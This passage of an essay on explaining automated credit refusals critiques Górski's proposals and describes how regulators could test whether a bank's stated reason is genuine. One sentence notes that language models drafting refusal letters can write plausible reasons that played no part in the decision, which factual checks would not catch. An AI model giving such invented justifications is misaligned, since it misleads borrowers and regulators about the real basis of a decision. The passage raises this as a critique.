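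Suppose a bank refuses a loan and writes: "Your debt payments take 45 per cent of your income. Our policy is not to lend above 40 per cent, because borrowers above that level often cannot meet an unexpected expense." The borrower can dispute the 45 per cent figure, argue that the policy is unreasonable or point out that one of the debts ends next month. If the bank had written only "Debts: −11 points", the borrower would have much less to argue with.

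But the letter could cite a real weakness in the application that was not the reason for the refusal. If ten common weaknesses each appeared independently in 20 per cent of approved loan applications, about 89 per cent of those applications (1 − 0.8¹⁰) would have at least one. An employee told to justify a refusal could therefore find something to cite in almost any file, even if it had not affected the model's output. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, supported by logical rules because such models can invent facts. Language models are also good at writing plausible reasons that played no part in a decision, and rules that check the facts in a letter would not catch those.

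A regulator can rerun a bank's model but not a judge's decision, which weakens the comparison between the two. A justification for a credit decision that left out the factors the model actually scored would break Regulation B in the United States and would be hard to reconcile with the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in Europe.

Górski's position on this is not entirely settled. Górski at one point asks for a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, but elsewhere proposes hiding the model's exact workings from the borrower and concentrating on the procedure around it. The first position is much easier to defend. It would also suit the directive, since a borrower can't tell whether a lender used relevant information without knowing what the model relied on.

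A regulator could check whether a bank's reason for refusing a loan is genuine by looking at how the bank treated other applicants. Suppose the refusal letter gives debt payments above 40 per cent of income as the reason, but the bank approved 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants above that level last year. That reason would also have justified refusing those 1,400, so it does not state the bank's real policy. Something else set this applicant apart, and the bank would have to disclose it.

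The regulator could also lower the applicant's debts in the file and run the model again. If the decision changes, the debts mattered, but they may have mattered even if it stays the same. This could happen in the earlier example, where high debts and recent credit applications each added the same 16 points. The regulator would therefore have to change the other factors too, separately and in combination. These checks require access to the bank's records and model, which a refused borrower doesn't have.
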